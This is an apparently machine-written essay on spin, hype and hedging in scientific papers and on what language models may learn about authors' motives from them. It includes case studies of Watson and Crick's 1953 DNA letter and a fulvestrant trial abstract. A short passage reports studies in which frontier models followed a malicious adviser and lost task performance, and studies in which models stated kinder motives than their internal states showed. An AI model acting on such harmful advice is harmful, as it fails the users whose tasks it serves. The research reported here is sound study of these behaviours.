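# Rhetoric, Spin and Social Signals in Scientific Papers, and What Language Models Learn from Them

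## What a scientific paper contains besides its findings

A scientific paper is a report of research written for other researchers, a few of whom usually review it before a journal publishes it. It is mainly about nature, such as what a drug did to a group of patients or how a molecule folds. But its authors also want readers to believe the result and cite it, and they have employers and funders to satisfy and often rivals to answer. Many of these motives leave traces in the text. Anything in a paper that gives readers information about its authors' standing, allegiances or aims, rather than about nature, is a social signal.

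Linguists and medical researchers have studied such traces for decades. A newer question is what language models learn from them. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers train most of them on scientific papers, among much else. The question matters to people who want scientific AI that knows little about humans, because they expect such a system to be worse at manipulating people. If a system learns a human model (whatever lets it predict what people believe, want or will do) from scientific papers, then leaving novels and web forums out of its training data removes less of that model than they might hope.

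### From the title to the acknowledgements

In an invented example, a team ran a trial of a new tablet for back pain. Before the trial began, the team named pain after twelve weeks as its primary outcome, the main test of the treatment. The tablet did no better than placebo on that test, though patients who took it seemed to sleep a little better.

A title can name the study's subject, as in "A randomized trial of a new tablet for back pain", or pick out its one pleasant result, as in "Better sleep with a new tablet for back pain". The author list follows, with each author's university or hospital. In laboratory science the person who did most of the work often comes first and the head of the group last, but the list is an imperfect record of who contributed what. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, analysed 17 million papers and found that the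 average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. They also measured output per person across all fields, giving each of a paper's *n* authors credit for 1/*n* of it. This fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, though it should have held steady if bigger teams were merely sharing out the work. Cunningham and colleagues suspect "gift" authorship, in which people who contributed little are named as authors, but they grant that large teams also spend more effort on coordination.

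Nearly everyone starts with the abstract; Van Hoesel's *A Brief Overview of Spin* cites a survey in which 98.6% of health researchers read it first. Emphasis therefore has the most effect there, and a reader who compares the abstract with the full results can learn what the authors would like people to remember. In the introduction, the authors argue that their question deserved an answer, usually by naming what earlier researchers left undone. This also places them in a field and shows whose work they think incomplete. The methods section is the most impersonal part, mostly doses and measurements, but it also records the authors' commitments. If they named pain as the primary outcome, a reader can see that a later emphasis on sleep is a change of subject. In the discussion, the authors interpret their results. Richard Horton analyzed discussion sections in 1995, looking for what he called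 "the conscious and unconscious tricks of authorial rhetoric".

A paper's reference list shows whom its authors credit and whom they leave out, and it can also reveal who the authors are. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models single texts and asked who had written them. Given 1,559 published peer reviews, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the rest. For 34 recent papers, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named an author of 12% from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The text of a paper evidently contains clues to its authors beyond its topic, though some of these may be technical details rather than style.

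Funding and conflict-of-interest statements list who paid for the work and who stands to gain from it. Van Hoesel cites two studies that found no significant link between industry funding and more favorable reporting, so the connection is less certain than it may seem.

Finally, papers contain acknowledgements. Those in Andreas (2022), *Language Models as Agent Models*, thank nine named people and the reviewers of a conference, and disclose funding from Sony and from a laboratory that MIT runs with IBM. One of the nine, Belinda Li, worked with Andreas on one of the studies on which the paper's argument rests. These details give some picture of a small professional circle, but they have no bearing on whether the argument is right.

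### Spin, hype, hedges, boosters and citation intent

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data support, whether or not it is deliberate. An example is *Patients on the tablet slept better, which confirms its value in back pain.* Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, whose 2010 study of clinical trials became the model for later work, included the words "from whatever motive" in their definition of spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* adopts that definition. *“Spin” in wound care research* quotes them as allowing for ignorance and unconscious bias as well as "wilful intent to deceive".

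Hype, or promotional language, consists of words that praise the work and that an editor could remove, or replace with neutral ones, without changing the information. In the sentence "This novel and rigorous trial enrolled 212 patients", the words "novel and rigorous" are hype. Researchers usually measure hype by counting words from a list, which is an imprecise method. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used has 139 entries, including "first" and "significant", which state plain facts in some sentences.

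A hedge weakens a claim, as in *The tablet may improve sleep*, and a booster strengthens it, as in *These data clearly show that the tablet improves sleep*. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) points out that "may" or "is associated with" can define the claim, so removing a hedge can change what is being claimed in a way that removing hype does not. Counting hedges also has limits, because the list of 57 hedges in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) includes words like "around" and "rather" regardless of how they are used in the sentence.

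Confident wording alone does not make a claim overstated, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that boosters such as "guaranteed" and "completely" grow more frequent as claims become more overstated, but somebody still has to check the evidence. Customs also differ between fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a language model to grade the claims, found hedges almost everywhere, with the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences. A sociologist's "may" is therefore partly custom, and is weaker evidence of private doubt than a mathematician's.

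These small words affect how language models rate papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded 504 papers and had three language models review them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models, and so did adding boosters to the cautious versions.

Citation intent describes whether a citation supports the cited work, contrasts with it, or merely mentions it. For example, the citation in *Unlike Larsen, who saw no change in sleep, we found an improvement* is a contrast.

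### What next-word prediction rewards

The first and longest stage in making a language model is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The training procedure checks which word really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this word would have had a higher probability. The penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so that for a text of words x₁ to xₙ the total is

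L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the training loss, and a word it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. The formula doesn't distinguish knowledge of nature from knowledge of people, so training favors any knowledge that lowers the loss.

The main result in the back-pain paper reads, *After twelve weeks, pain scores did not differ significantly between tablet and placebo (P = 0.43) …* The P value means that, if the tablet did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 43 times in 100. The usual threshold for significance is 5 in 100.

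A neutral author continues: *… and these results do not support the use of the tablet for back pain.*

An author who spins continues: *… but an encouraging trend toward better sleep points to a meaningful benefit.*

Real papers contain wording like that in the second version. In reports of trials in myeloma, a blood cancer, authors described non-significant results as "encouraging" or as a "trend toward improvement", according to *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*.

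The figure 0.43 does not determine whether the next word is "and" or "but". Suppose the two are equally common in papers of this kind. A model that has learned only this gives each a probability of 0.5, and its average penalty is 0.69. Now suppose the introduction contains a clue, such as lavish praise of the tablet, and a second model has learned to weigh such clues. If it can give one of the words a probability of 0.8 and be right four times in five, its average penalty drops to 0.50. The improvement comes from information about the author, since both models had the same information about the tablet.

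It is harder to say whether the second model then represents the author's aim or only a correlation between words. Andreas argues that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. An author's beliefs and desires produce an intention, which produces the words. The model is given only the words, but the hidden causes shape the whole document, so inferring them helps with every later prediction. To demonstrate this, Andreas made an artificial encyclopedia with three kinds of author: those who believed one set of statements, those who believed another, and those who believed both. Andreas then trained a small network on 10,000 of the articles, without labels showing who wrote each one. A simple statistical readout of the network's internal state partway through an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state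 to the average for the first kind, the network produced that kind's statements 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and found a single unit in it whose activity distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy.

Both cases are easier than spin. Someone who dislikes a pair of trousers says so in the review, and the toy encyclopedia's contributors differ in what they openly state, but an author who deliberately spins a failed trial has every reason to write like one who is merely hopeful. Andreas concedes that the experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

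### Reproducing, recognizing, inferring, using

If a language model writes "an encouraging trend" after P = 0.43, it is reproducing the pattern. Recognizing means spotting the pattern when asked, for instance by marking the sentence as spin. Inferring means explaining why the author chose it. Using means choosing it to influence a particular reader, such as a busy doctor, and leaving it out for a statistician because it would annoy them.

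Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. The toy network reproduced each kind of author but could not answer questions about any of them; the 98% came from a readout that Andreas trained separately. A model can also identify an author without being able to imitate them recognizably. Desai and colleagues took 166 Reddit accounts that Claude Opus 5.5 rated as familiar and could identify from genuine comments, and had the model write two comments in the style of each. When shown its own imitations, the model named the right account for only 74.

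A reader can recognize spin in a paper without knowing the motive behind it. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* draws on documents from litigation over the epilepsy drug Neurontin, and reports spin in publications from 8 of 12 trials. For one of these trials, internal company emails record the decision to spin the findings. The proof of intent comes from the emails, since an author who honestly believed in the drug could have written the same article.

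Models also judge motives unevenly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first used short scenarios that stated what a speaker would earn by recommending a product. Models without extended reasoning discounted the advice much as people do, with correlations above 0.9. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation with a rational standard fell below 0.2. A scientific paper is more like the videos than the scenarios, because the incentive, if the paper states it at all, appears pages away from the claim.

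*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used short stories to test whether small open models apply what they infer about a character's mental state. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that it failed to apply what it could already state. *SimpleToM* (2024), the source of the stories, reports a drop of at least 30% from the first task to the second in larger models too, including GPT-5.

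The same split appears when models act. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models a malicious adviser, and the models' success at web, shopping and coding tasks fell by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions from −1 to 1, the models gave the bad ones −0.47 on average and the good ones 0.54. None of these experiments tests persuasion. Testing it would require changing the reader and seeing whether the model adapts its wording to suit.

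### The open web and human ratings

Even a clear result on one of the four abilities would not show where the model acquired it, because most models have learned from far more than papers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and web forums as typical pretraining text, and gives an example of what a model needs to predict such text. Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what she does not know and what he wants. Such stories are common on the web, and a model could apply what it learns from them to researchers reporting a clinical trial. It could also have learned about spin directly from text such as van Hoesel's overview, a blog post that lists five common spin practices in plain English.

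In later training, developers reinforce the answers they prefer, often using human ratings. Robinson and colleagues suspect that this makes models too trusting of advice. It may also affect what models say about motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models with such training credited a whistleblower with kinder motives than people did. The researchers compared the models' stated ratings with readings of their internal states. The stated ratings were higher than the internal readings for duty and concern for others. The two matched for self-interest and intent to harm, so the models were not understating bad motives relative to their internal states. If a model gives a charitable explanation of why some authors spun their trial, the charity could therefore come as much from later training as from any paper.

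Language models now write some of the text in scientific papers, so a model trained on recent papers learns partly from the output of earlier models, including any habits those models picked up from the web and from their raters. In the four scientific fields that Cunningham and colleagues compared, abstracts with the strongest signs of AI writing contained about 30% more hype words than those with the weakest. Part of that gap may arise because both measures count showy vocabulary.

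To test whether a model learned an ability from papers, researchers would want to compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining text included papers, before either is trained further. When an ordinary commercial assistant correctly flags spin in an abstract, this is good evidence that it can recognize spin but very weak evidence that it learned to do so from papers.

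## Persuasion in Watson and Crick's 1953 letter on DNA

DNA is the molecule that carries genes. In April 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick, of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, proposed that it consists of two chains coiled round a common axis and held together by pairs of chemical units called bases. Their letter, Watson and Crick (1953), *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids*, took up about a page of the journal *Nature*. The same issue contained two papers of X-ray evidence from King's College London, one by Maurice Wilkins and two colleagues and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Scholars of scientific writing have analysed the letter almost word by word, and historians have reconstructed much of the history behind it, so we can compare what a careful reader might infer about Watson and Crick with what archives and their own recollections add.

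### The letter on its own

The letter opens with the sentence "We wish to suggest a structure for the salt of deoxyribose nucleic acid." Charles Bazerman, who studies scientific writing, finds both humility and boldness in this. He argues in *What Written Knowledge Does* (1988) that Watson and Crick only "suggest" a structure because whether they are right depends on nature, and that they can word the claim so mildly because they expect to be right. In the next sentence, they write that the structure has "novel features which are of considerable biological interest". The words "novel" and "considerable" come close to mild hype.

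The linguist John Swales, in *Genre Analysis* (1990), described three moves that authors make in a typical introduction. They establish a territory by showing that a topic matters or by reviewing earlier work, they find a gap in it, and they fill the gap with their own study. The introduction to a trial of a back-pain tablet might say that back pain is common, that nobody has tested this tablet against placebo, and that this trial does so. Watson and Crick begin with the last move, by announcing their structure. Their remark about biological interest is then enough to establish the territory because, as Bazerman points out, their readers already knew where such a claim fit and needed little guidance. Next they create a gap by arguing that the existing proposals fail, which Swales calls counter-claiming, and in the fourth paragraph they fill it with "a radically different structure".

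The main rival model, by the American chemists Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, had three chains, with the phosphates near the axis and the bases on the outside. Watson and Crick call it "unsatisfactory" for two reasons. First, they believe that the X-ray pictures come from the salt of DNA, which lacks the acidic hydrogen atoms of the free acid. Without those atoms it is unclear what would hold the structure together, especially since the negatively charged phosphates at its centre would repel each other. Second, some unbonded atoms would be too close together. They note that Pauling and Corey "kindly" let them see the manuscript before publication. They write only that another three-chain model, by Bruce Fraser of King's, is "rather ill-defined" and that they will not comment on it.

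Ken Hyland's *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998), which deals with papers in cell and molecular biology, distinguishes hedges that fit a claim to the evidence, hedges that protect the writer if the claim proves wrong, and hedges that leave the reader room to disagree. When Watson and Crick call their model "roughly compatible" with the experimental data, they are describing the fit accurately. "In our opinion" softens their attack on Pauling and Corey by presenting it as two people's view. Their statement that the structure "must be regarded as unproved" until someone checks it against better data might protect them from being wrong, or might simply be accurate. Hyland stresses that a single hedge often serves several purposes, and a reader cannot tell from the wording which of them the writer cared about.

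According to Hyland, boosters also leave readers less room for other views. The letter has few, but one is in its most famous sentence. Near the end, Watson and Crick write that it "has not escaped our notice" that the pairing of the bases "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism for the genetic material". "Immediately" is the booster, while "suggests" and "possible" are hedges. The letter does not describe the mechanism, but a reader can work it out because adenine pairs only with thymine, and guanine only with cytosine. If the chains separate, each therefore determines the sequence of a new partner.

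Two passages in the letter concern the unpublished work at King's. Watson and Crick write that they were "not aware of the details" of the results in the companion papers when they devised their structure, which rests "mainly though not entirely" on published data and on arguments about how atoms fit together in space. In the acknowledgements, they write that they were stimulated by "a knowledge of the general nature" of unpublished results and ideas from Wilkins, Franklin and their co-workers. The phrase "general nature" works like a hedge, but it makes a debt sound smaller instead of weakening a finding, as most hedges do.

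### The contrast with Avery's paper

Nine years earlier, Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty had published the first evidence that genes consist of DNA. In their experiments, DNA from virulent pneumonia bacteria made less virulent ones virulent, and these passed the change on to their descendants. Most biologists at the time thought genes consisted of protein, and the 1944 paper had far less immediate effect than Watson and Crick's.

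In *The Birth of Molecular Biology* (1984), the rhetorician S. Michael Halloran compared the ethos of the letter, meaning the character that speakers present to their audience, with that of the 1944 paper by Avery's group. Watson and Crick write as "we", treat the idea openly as theirs and tell readers that it matters, whereas Avery's group are impersonal and guarded. Halloran thought this manner contributed to the letter's influence by giving later molecular biologists an example of how to present themselves. Moore extended the comparison in *Writing About Biology* (2000). The 1944 paper has about 7,500 words to the letter's 900. Avery's group call themselves "the writers", describe their work as a "more detailed analysis" of a known process, and do not mention DNA until about halfway through. Moore considers such choices a major reason why the paper had so little immediate impact.

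Moore supports this partly with two of Crick's phrases, "minimum of hedging" and "unmarred by any trace of algebra", but misapplies them to the April letter. In Crick (1974), *The double helix*, an anniversary article in *Nature*, they describe a second paper that Watson and Crick published in the same journal five weeks later. Crick thought the tone of the April letter "rather muted" apart from its first paragraph, and wrote that a casual reader could easily have overlooked the significance of that first set of papers.

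The two publications also differ in much besides style. Avery's group were asking biologists to give up a belief about what genes are, and *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) treats the mixed reception of their work as a question of how scientists assessed the evidence. Comparing one bold paper with one cautious one can't separate the effect of the writing from that of the content. When the biologist Gunther Stent argued that style matters as much as content in a discovery, Crick was sceptical and replied that the molecule had style "quite as much as the scientists".

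The comparison is more useful for showing how little a paper's caution reveals about its causes. In May 1943 Avery wrote to his brother Roy that the substance might be a gene, and that it was wiser to burst one's own bubbles before somebody else tried to. According to Moore, McCarty later recalled that Avery also had "nagging doubts". Someone who read only the 1944 paper would see that its authors were cautious, but not how much of their caution came from doubt and how much from fear of looking foolish.

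### What Crick and the historians add

Crick describes the "notice" sentence as a compromise and "a claim to priority". He wanted to discuss the genetic implications, but Watson, who periodically feared that the structure was wrong and that he "had made an ass of himself", was against it. Crick gave way but insisted on including something, since otherwise someone else would write in to suggest them and assume that he and Watson had been too blind to see them.

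Bazerman explains the same sentence more courteously. Any competent biologist could see the implications, he says, so it would have been presumptuous and tedious to spell them out. This is a reasonable account of how the sentence works for readers, but Bazerman notes that close reading gives no firm evidence of what authors intended. Crick was writing 21 years after the event, and his account may be neater than what happened, but the timing supports it. He recalls that he and Watson had not yet seen the papers from King's when they sent their first draft there, and that the strong evidence in those papers gave Watson the confidence to agree to a second paper that spelled out the copying mechanism.

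The polite paragraph about Pauling also had a background of rivalry. In *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to the discovery of DNA’s structure*, Cobb and Comfort (2023) drew on archives for biographies of Crick and Watson. They report that Lawrence Bragg, the head of the Cavendish, had a long-standing rivalry with Pauling and encouraged the pair to return to model-building when Pauling's manuscript arrived. Watson then went to King's to show off Pauling's blunder. Crick seems to have feared Pauling even after the model was complete. The science writer Matt Ridley infers this from a March 1953 letter in which Wilkins asks Crick what they could do if Franklin wanted to see Pauling. In a letter to Crick of 18 March, Wilkins (1953) had also asked that Fraser have a chance to publish his model, although it was wrong. This may be why Watson and Crick mention the model but refuse to discuss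 it.

Cobb and Comfort reject the popular story that Watson saw Photograph 51, an X-ray picture that Franklin and Gosling had taken, and recognized at once what Franklin had failed to see. The picture showed only that one form of DNA was probably some kind of helix, which nobody doubted. A report on research at King's, which Crick's supervisor Max Perutz had received on an official visit and passed on, was more useful. In it Franklin confirmed that the structure repeats every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). She also gave a crystal symmetry that implied an even number of chains running in opposite directions, though she did not see this. By Cobb and Comfort's account, Watson and Crick found the structure through six weeks of calculation and fiddling with cardboard models, then used the King's data, without permission, to confirm it.

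Crick gave the data a slightly larger role, writing in 1974 that he and Watson had deduced the opposite directions of the chains from Franklin's measurements. Cobb and Comfort hold that the crystal's symmetry only corroborated a finished model. On either account, Watson and Crick knew the symmetry, which is more than the "general nature" of the results. Cobb and Comfort conclude that the letter's statements about King's are true only on "highly charitable interpretations" of the words "details" and "mainly though not entirely".

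Watson and Crick write that they "assumed" an angle of 36° between neighbouring units on a chain. Ten such steps make a full turn, and at 3.4 ångströms a step the structure repeats every 34 ångströms. Wilkins had told them about the 34-ångström repeat, and perhaps also that it contained ten units, though they lost sight of both facts at times while they worked. A reader would not suspect his contribution from the letter's numbers, which look like a free choice by two modellers.

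The published acknowledgement was at least slightly more generous than the one in an earlier typescript. *A Structure for D.N.A*, the typescript, refers to the "results" of the King's group, while the published letter refers to their "results and ideas". Wilkins had sent Crick a note headed "Suggested modification to your MSS", now among the *Letters to Crick from Maurice Wilkins*, so the final wording may not be entirely Watson and Crick's own. They went much further in a full account submitted in August 1953 and published the next year, writing that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible".

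Some of these motives a reader could have found in the letter, and others not.

| Motive | Could a reader infer it from the letter alone? |
|---|---|
| To replace Pauling and Corey's model | Yes. The authors attack it before they describe their own. |
| To get credit for the copying idea | Perhaps. They mention the idea and do not explain it, but Bazerman's courteous reading fits too. |
| To avoid embarrassment if the model was wrong | Only as a guess, because "unproved" was also true. |
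| To stay ahead of Pauling | No. Their criticism is all chemistry, and they call him kind. |
| To settle a disagreement between the two authors | No. They write as "we" throughout. |
| To oblige Wilkins over Fraser's model | No. |
| To play down the debt to King's | A reader might suspect it, since the wording is so careful, but could not see what the authors had left out. |

Cobb and Comfort show that the letter understated the debt, but even with the archives, it remains uncertain whether Watson and Crick meant to hide it. The leading scientists at the Cavendish thought the use of the data quite normal.

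### Impersonal papers, personal explanations

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a talk for the BBC, Peter Medawar (1964), a Nobel laureate in medicine, argued that the usual form of a paper inevitably misrepresents the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of misreporting facts. He said that authors pretend in the results section to have gathered information without preconceptions, then pretend in the discussion to ask for the first time whether it means anything. Medawar held that scientists actually begin with a guess, which determines what they think is worth observing, and that they should put the discussion first and admit to the guess. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, add that the format leaves authors no room to discuss the thoughts that led to their experiments.

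Medawar's charge that scientific papers hide the thinking behind them applies only partly to the DNA letter. Watson and Crick put their hypothesis in the first sentence, much as Medawar recommended, and do not pretend to have collected facts with an open mind. But the structure appears, in Crick's words, "like a rabbit out of a hat", and the letter omits the cardboard models and the wrong turns. The charge does not cover the dispute over the King's data, which is about where information came from, something authors could state in any format.

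Scientists do talk about the human side of research, as the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay found in *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984). They interviewed 34 biochemists who worked on how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries much of a cell's energy, and compared the interviews with the papers. One paper presented a new idea as suggested by recent results from several laboratories. In his interview, a co-author remembered the head of his group rushing into a seminar, pulling him aside and selling him the idea in about thirty seconds.

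The interviewees also explained truth and error differently. They said they held their own views because of the evidence, while their opponents were wrong because they were stubborn, had strong personalities or had too much invested in an old theory. Gilbert and Mulkay called the first way of talking the empiricist repertoire and the second the contingent repertoire. They did not treat contingent explanations as the truth behind empiricist ones, because rival scientists explained each other's mistakes in the same way and could not all be right.

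The DNA story fits this pattern fairly well. In print, the 1953 letter rejects Pauling's model because of electric charges and distances between atoms. In private, people discussed character. Wilkins's reply to the news of the double helix begins by calling Crick and Watson "a couple of old rogues", according to the catalogue of the *Letters to Crick from Maurice Wilkins*. A language model trained only on research papers would see many technical objections and very few personal remarks. It could learn to dismiss a rival on technical grounds without learning that chemists also take pleasure in beating their rivals.

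### From one letter to an archive

A single paper seems to teach the forms of persuasion better than the motives, because the forms are in the text and can easily be copied without the reasons for them. Cobb and Comfort, for example, write "It has not escaped our notice" as a joke when they discuss an unpublished magazine article from 1953 that treats Franklin as an equal. They have no priority to protect. A language model that put the phrase in a suitable place would be reproducing the pattern, which would not show that it could infer why Crick had insisted on the original.

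But models learn from many papers, and a reader who compares papers can find things that no single one reveals. The second *Nature* paper shows that Watson and Crick had more to say about copying than they included in their April letter. The 1954 account makes clear that they owed more to King's than they had first implied. Both are ordinary research papers, and they expose these discrepancies without explaining them, since neither mentions Watson's fear of looking like an ass. Still, a model that learned to notice such discrepancies would have learned something beyond wording.

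Scientific journals also print much besides research. Crick's remark about priority, for example, appeared in *Nature* itself. *Mapping Nature's scientist* (Jensen, Parks and colleagues, 2019) analysed 68 pieces on Franklin and DNA that the journal published between 1958 and 2015, including 22 reviews, 12 commentaries, eight letters to the editor and four obituaries. Almost all of them tell the story as a drama, often in the first person, and one from 2010 includes a cast list. Developers who trained a model only on scientific journals, hoping to limit what it learned about people, would therefore include such pieces unless they filtered the articles by type. Published peer reviews, such as those Desai and colleagues had models use to identify the reviewers, would add more opinions about authors and their claims.

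Such sources are frank, but less trustworthy about motives than they seem. Watson defended his 1968 memoir, *The Double Helix*, to Wilkins as an unvarnished portrait of ambition and competition. Matthew Cobb calls its story "a lot of hokum" in an interview with LeMieux, *Reflections on the Double Helix’s Platinum Anniversary*, and he and Comfort regard the scene with Photograph 51 as a literary device. Scholars also disagree about whether Franklin knew that Watson and Crick's model depended on her data. Jensen and colleagues write that she died without knowing. Cobb and Comfort think she knew, partly because her colleague Pauline Cowan wrote to Crick in January 1953 that Perutz already knew more about the work than an upcoming talk by Franklin and Gosling was likely to convey. Cowan's letter is good evidence that the laboratories shared news freely, but weaker evidence that Franklin accepted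 what Watson and Crick did with it. A language model trained on both accounts would learn how people attribute motives to scientists, but not necessarily which attributions are right.

The letter is also too famous to be a good test of whether a language model can infer motives. If a model answers that the "notice" sentence was a claim to priority, it may only be repeating Crick's own explanation. A fairer test would use an obscure paper whose authors explained their motives in private correspondence that was kept out of the training data.

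## Spin in reports of trials that missed their main outcome

Persuasion is easier to check in a clinical trial than in the DNA letter because a trial has a primary outcome. If the treatment fails on that outcome and the authors still recommend the treatment, a reader can compare the recommendation with the results.

### A breast cancer trial in two versions

Osborne, Pippen and colleagues (2002), in *Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole*, compared a monthly injection of fulvestrant with a daily oral dose of anastrozole. Both are hormone treatments, and the trial enrolled 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed again, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Boutron and colleagues later rewrote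 the abstract to remove its spin, for an experiment on how clinicians read such abstracts. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, print the two versions side by side. The rewritten version hides the drugs' names, which the table restores.

| Part of the abstract | Published version | Version without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression (primary outcome) | Fulvestrant "was as effective as" anastrozole: hazard ratio 0.92, P = 0.43; medians 5.4 and 3.4 months | Fulvestrant "was not more effective than" anastrozole; same figures |
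| Time to treatment failure | Absent | No significant difference (P = 0.69); medians 4.6 and 3.3 months |
| Deaths | Absent | 35.4% with fulvestrant, 33.5% with anastrozole |
| Tumour response | 17.5% in both groups | Same |
| Clinical benefit (tumour shrank or stayed stable for 24 weeks) | 42.2% and 36.1%, P = 0.26 | Absent |
| Duration of response | Medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months in women who responded; ratio of 1.35 across all patients, P < 0.01 | Only the ratio across all patients |
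| Conclusion | "At least as effective", with end points "slightly favoring" fulvestrant; an additional treatment option | "Not more effective" |

The hazard ratio of 0.92 means that, at any given time, cancer was progressing at a rate 8% lower in the fulvestrant group. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values plausible given the data, runs from 0.74 to 1.14, so the true rate could be anywhere from 26% lower with fulvestrant to 14% higher. The hazard ratio compares the groups over the whole follow-up. The medians look more impressive, but each marks only the time by which half of a group had progressed.

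Osborne and colleagues conclude from these figures that fulvestrant was as effective as anastrozole. But a small enough trial will nearly always fail to find a difference even if there is one, so failing to find one doesn't show that the drugs are equally effective. With two equal groups, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d, where d is the number of patients whose disease progressed. If only 20 women had progressed, the same hazard ratio of 0.92 would have had a confidence interval from about 0.38 to 2.2. Osborne and colleagues could still have written "as effective as", even though the data would have been compatible with fulvestrant doubling the rate of progression.

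To show that one drug is about as good as another, researchers have to decide in advance how much worse it could be and still be acceptable. If they would accept a rate of progression up to 20% higher, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 1.20. The interval in this trial ends at 1.14, so the trial meets that limit but would miss a limit of 10%. Osborne and colleagues give no limit in their abstract, so a reader can't tell what limit they had in mind, or whether they had one. Their claim still has some support, because the interval makes a much higher rate unlikely. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved fulvestrant in April 2002, four months before the paper appeared, based on this trial and a European one.

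The most striking result in the published abstract is that responses lasted a median of 19.0 months with fulvestrant, against 10.8 with the other drug. These medians cover only the women whose tumours shrank, about 36 in one group and 34 in the other. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the responders within them, because the drugs may affect who responds. A second analysis, across all patients, also favoured fulvestrant. Boutron and colleagues dropped the medians but kept this analysis. They objected to a favourable secondary result influencing the conclusion, but evidently did not regard reporting one as spin.

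The choice of results is at least as revealing as the wording. Osborne and colleagues reported the clinical benefit rate in their abstract, which favoured fulvestrant, though not significantly. They left out the time to treatment failure, where the groups were closer, and deaths, which were slightly more common with fulvestrant. Boutron and colleagues left out the first and reported the other two, so their version is not perfectly neutral either. Its conclusion also goes a little too far, since an interval that reaches down to 0.74 is compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

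Sometimes, though, a non-significant result is strong evidence that a treatment does not work. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 such results for primary outcomes. For 69% of them, the data were more than ten times as probable if the treatment had no effect as if it had the effect that the investigators had specified in advance. The P value was a poor guide to which results these were.

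The claim that the two drugs were equally good soon appeared without qualifications. Webster, Vergote and colleagues (2002) put it in the title of their report on the European trial, *Fulvestrant, Formerly ICI 182,780, Is as Effective as Anastrozole in Postmenopausal Women*. The abstract of a follow-up paper, *Fulvestrant versus anastrozole for the treatment of advanced breast carcinoma* (2005), began from the premise that fulvestrant "was shown previously to be as effective".

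### Types of spin and how raters code them

Researchers who count spin usually work from a list of strategies that Boutron and colleagues drew up in 2010. Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, used a version with five entries. Applied to the invented trial of a back-pain tablet, they are:

- Emphasizing a significant result other than the primary outcome, such as better sleep, a benefit in women only, or less pain than at the start of the trial among patients on the tablet (those on placebo may have improved just as much).
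- Treating a non-significant difference between two drugs as proof that both work equally well.
- Stressing the tablet's benefit although the difference in pain was not significant.
- Reporting the one primary outcome that succeeded and ignoring others that failed.
- Reporting pain at four weeks, when the difference was significant, although the main test came at twelve.

Osborne and colleagues used the second strategy, and their conclusion leans on the first.

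Two members of Muller's team independently read the results and conclusions of each report and marked each strategy as present or absent. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third researcher if necessary. The team had already excluded 40 trials designed to show that one treatment was no worse than another, in which "as good as" can be a legitimate conclusion.

Even trained raters disagree fairly often. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* reports an average kappa of 0.56 between two reviewers judging spin. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both reviewers found spin in half of the texts, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.56 would mean that they agreed on 78%. Reviewers then settle their disagreements by discussion, so the final percentages don't show how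 many cases were close calls.

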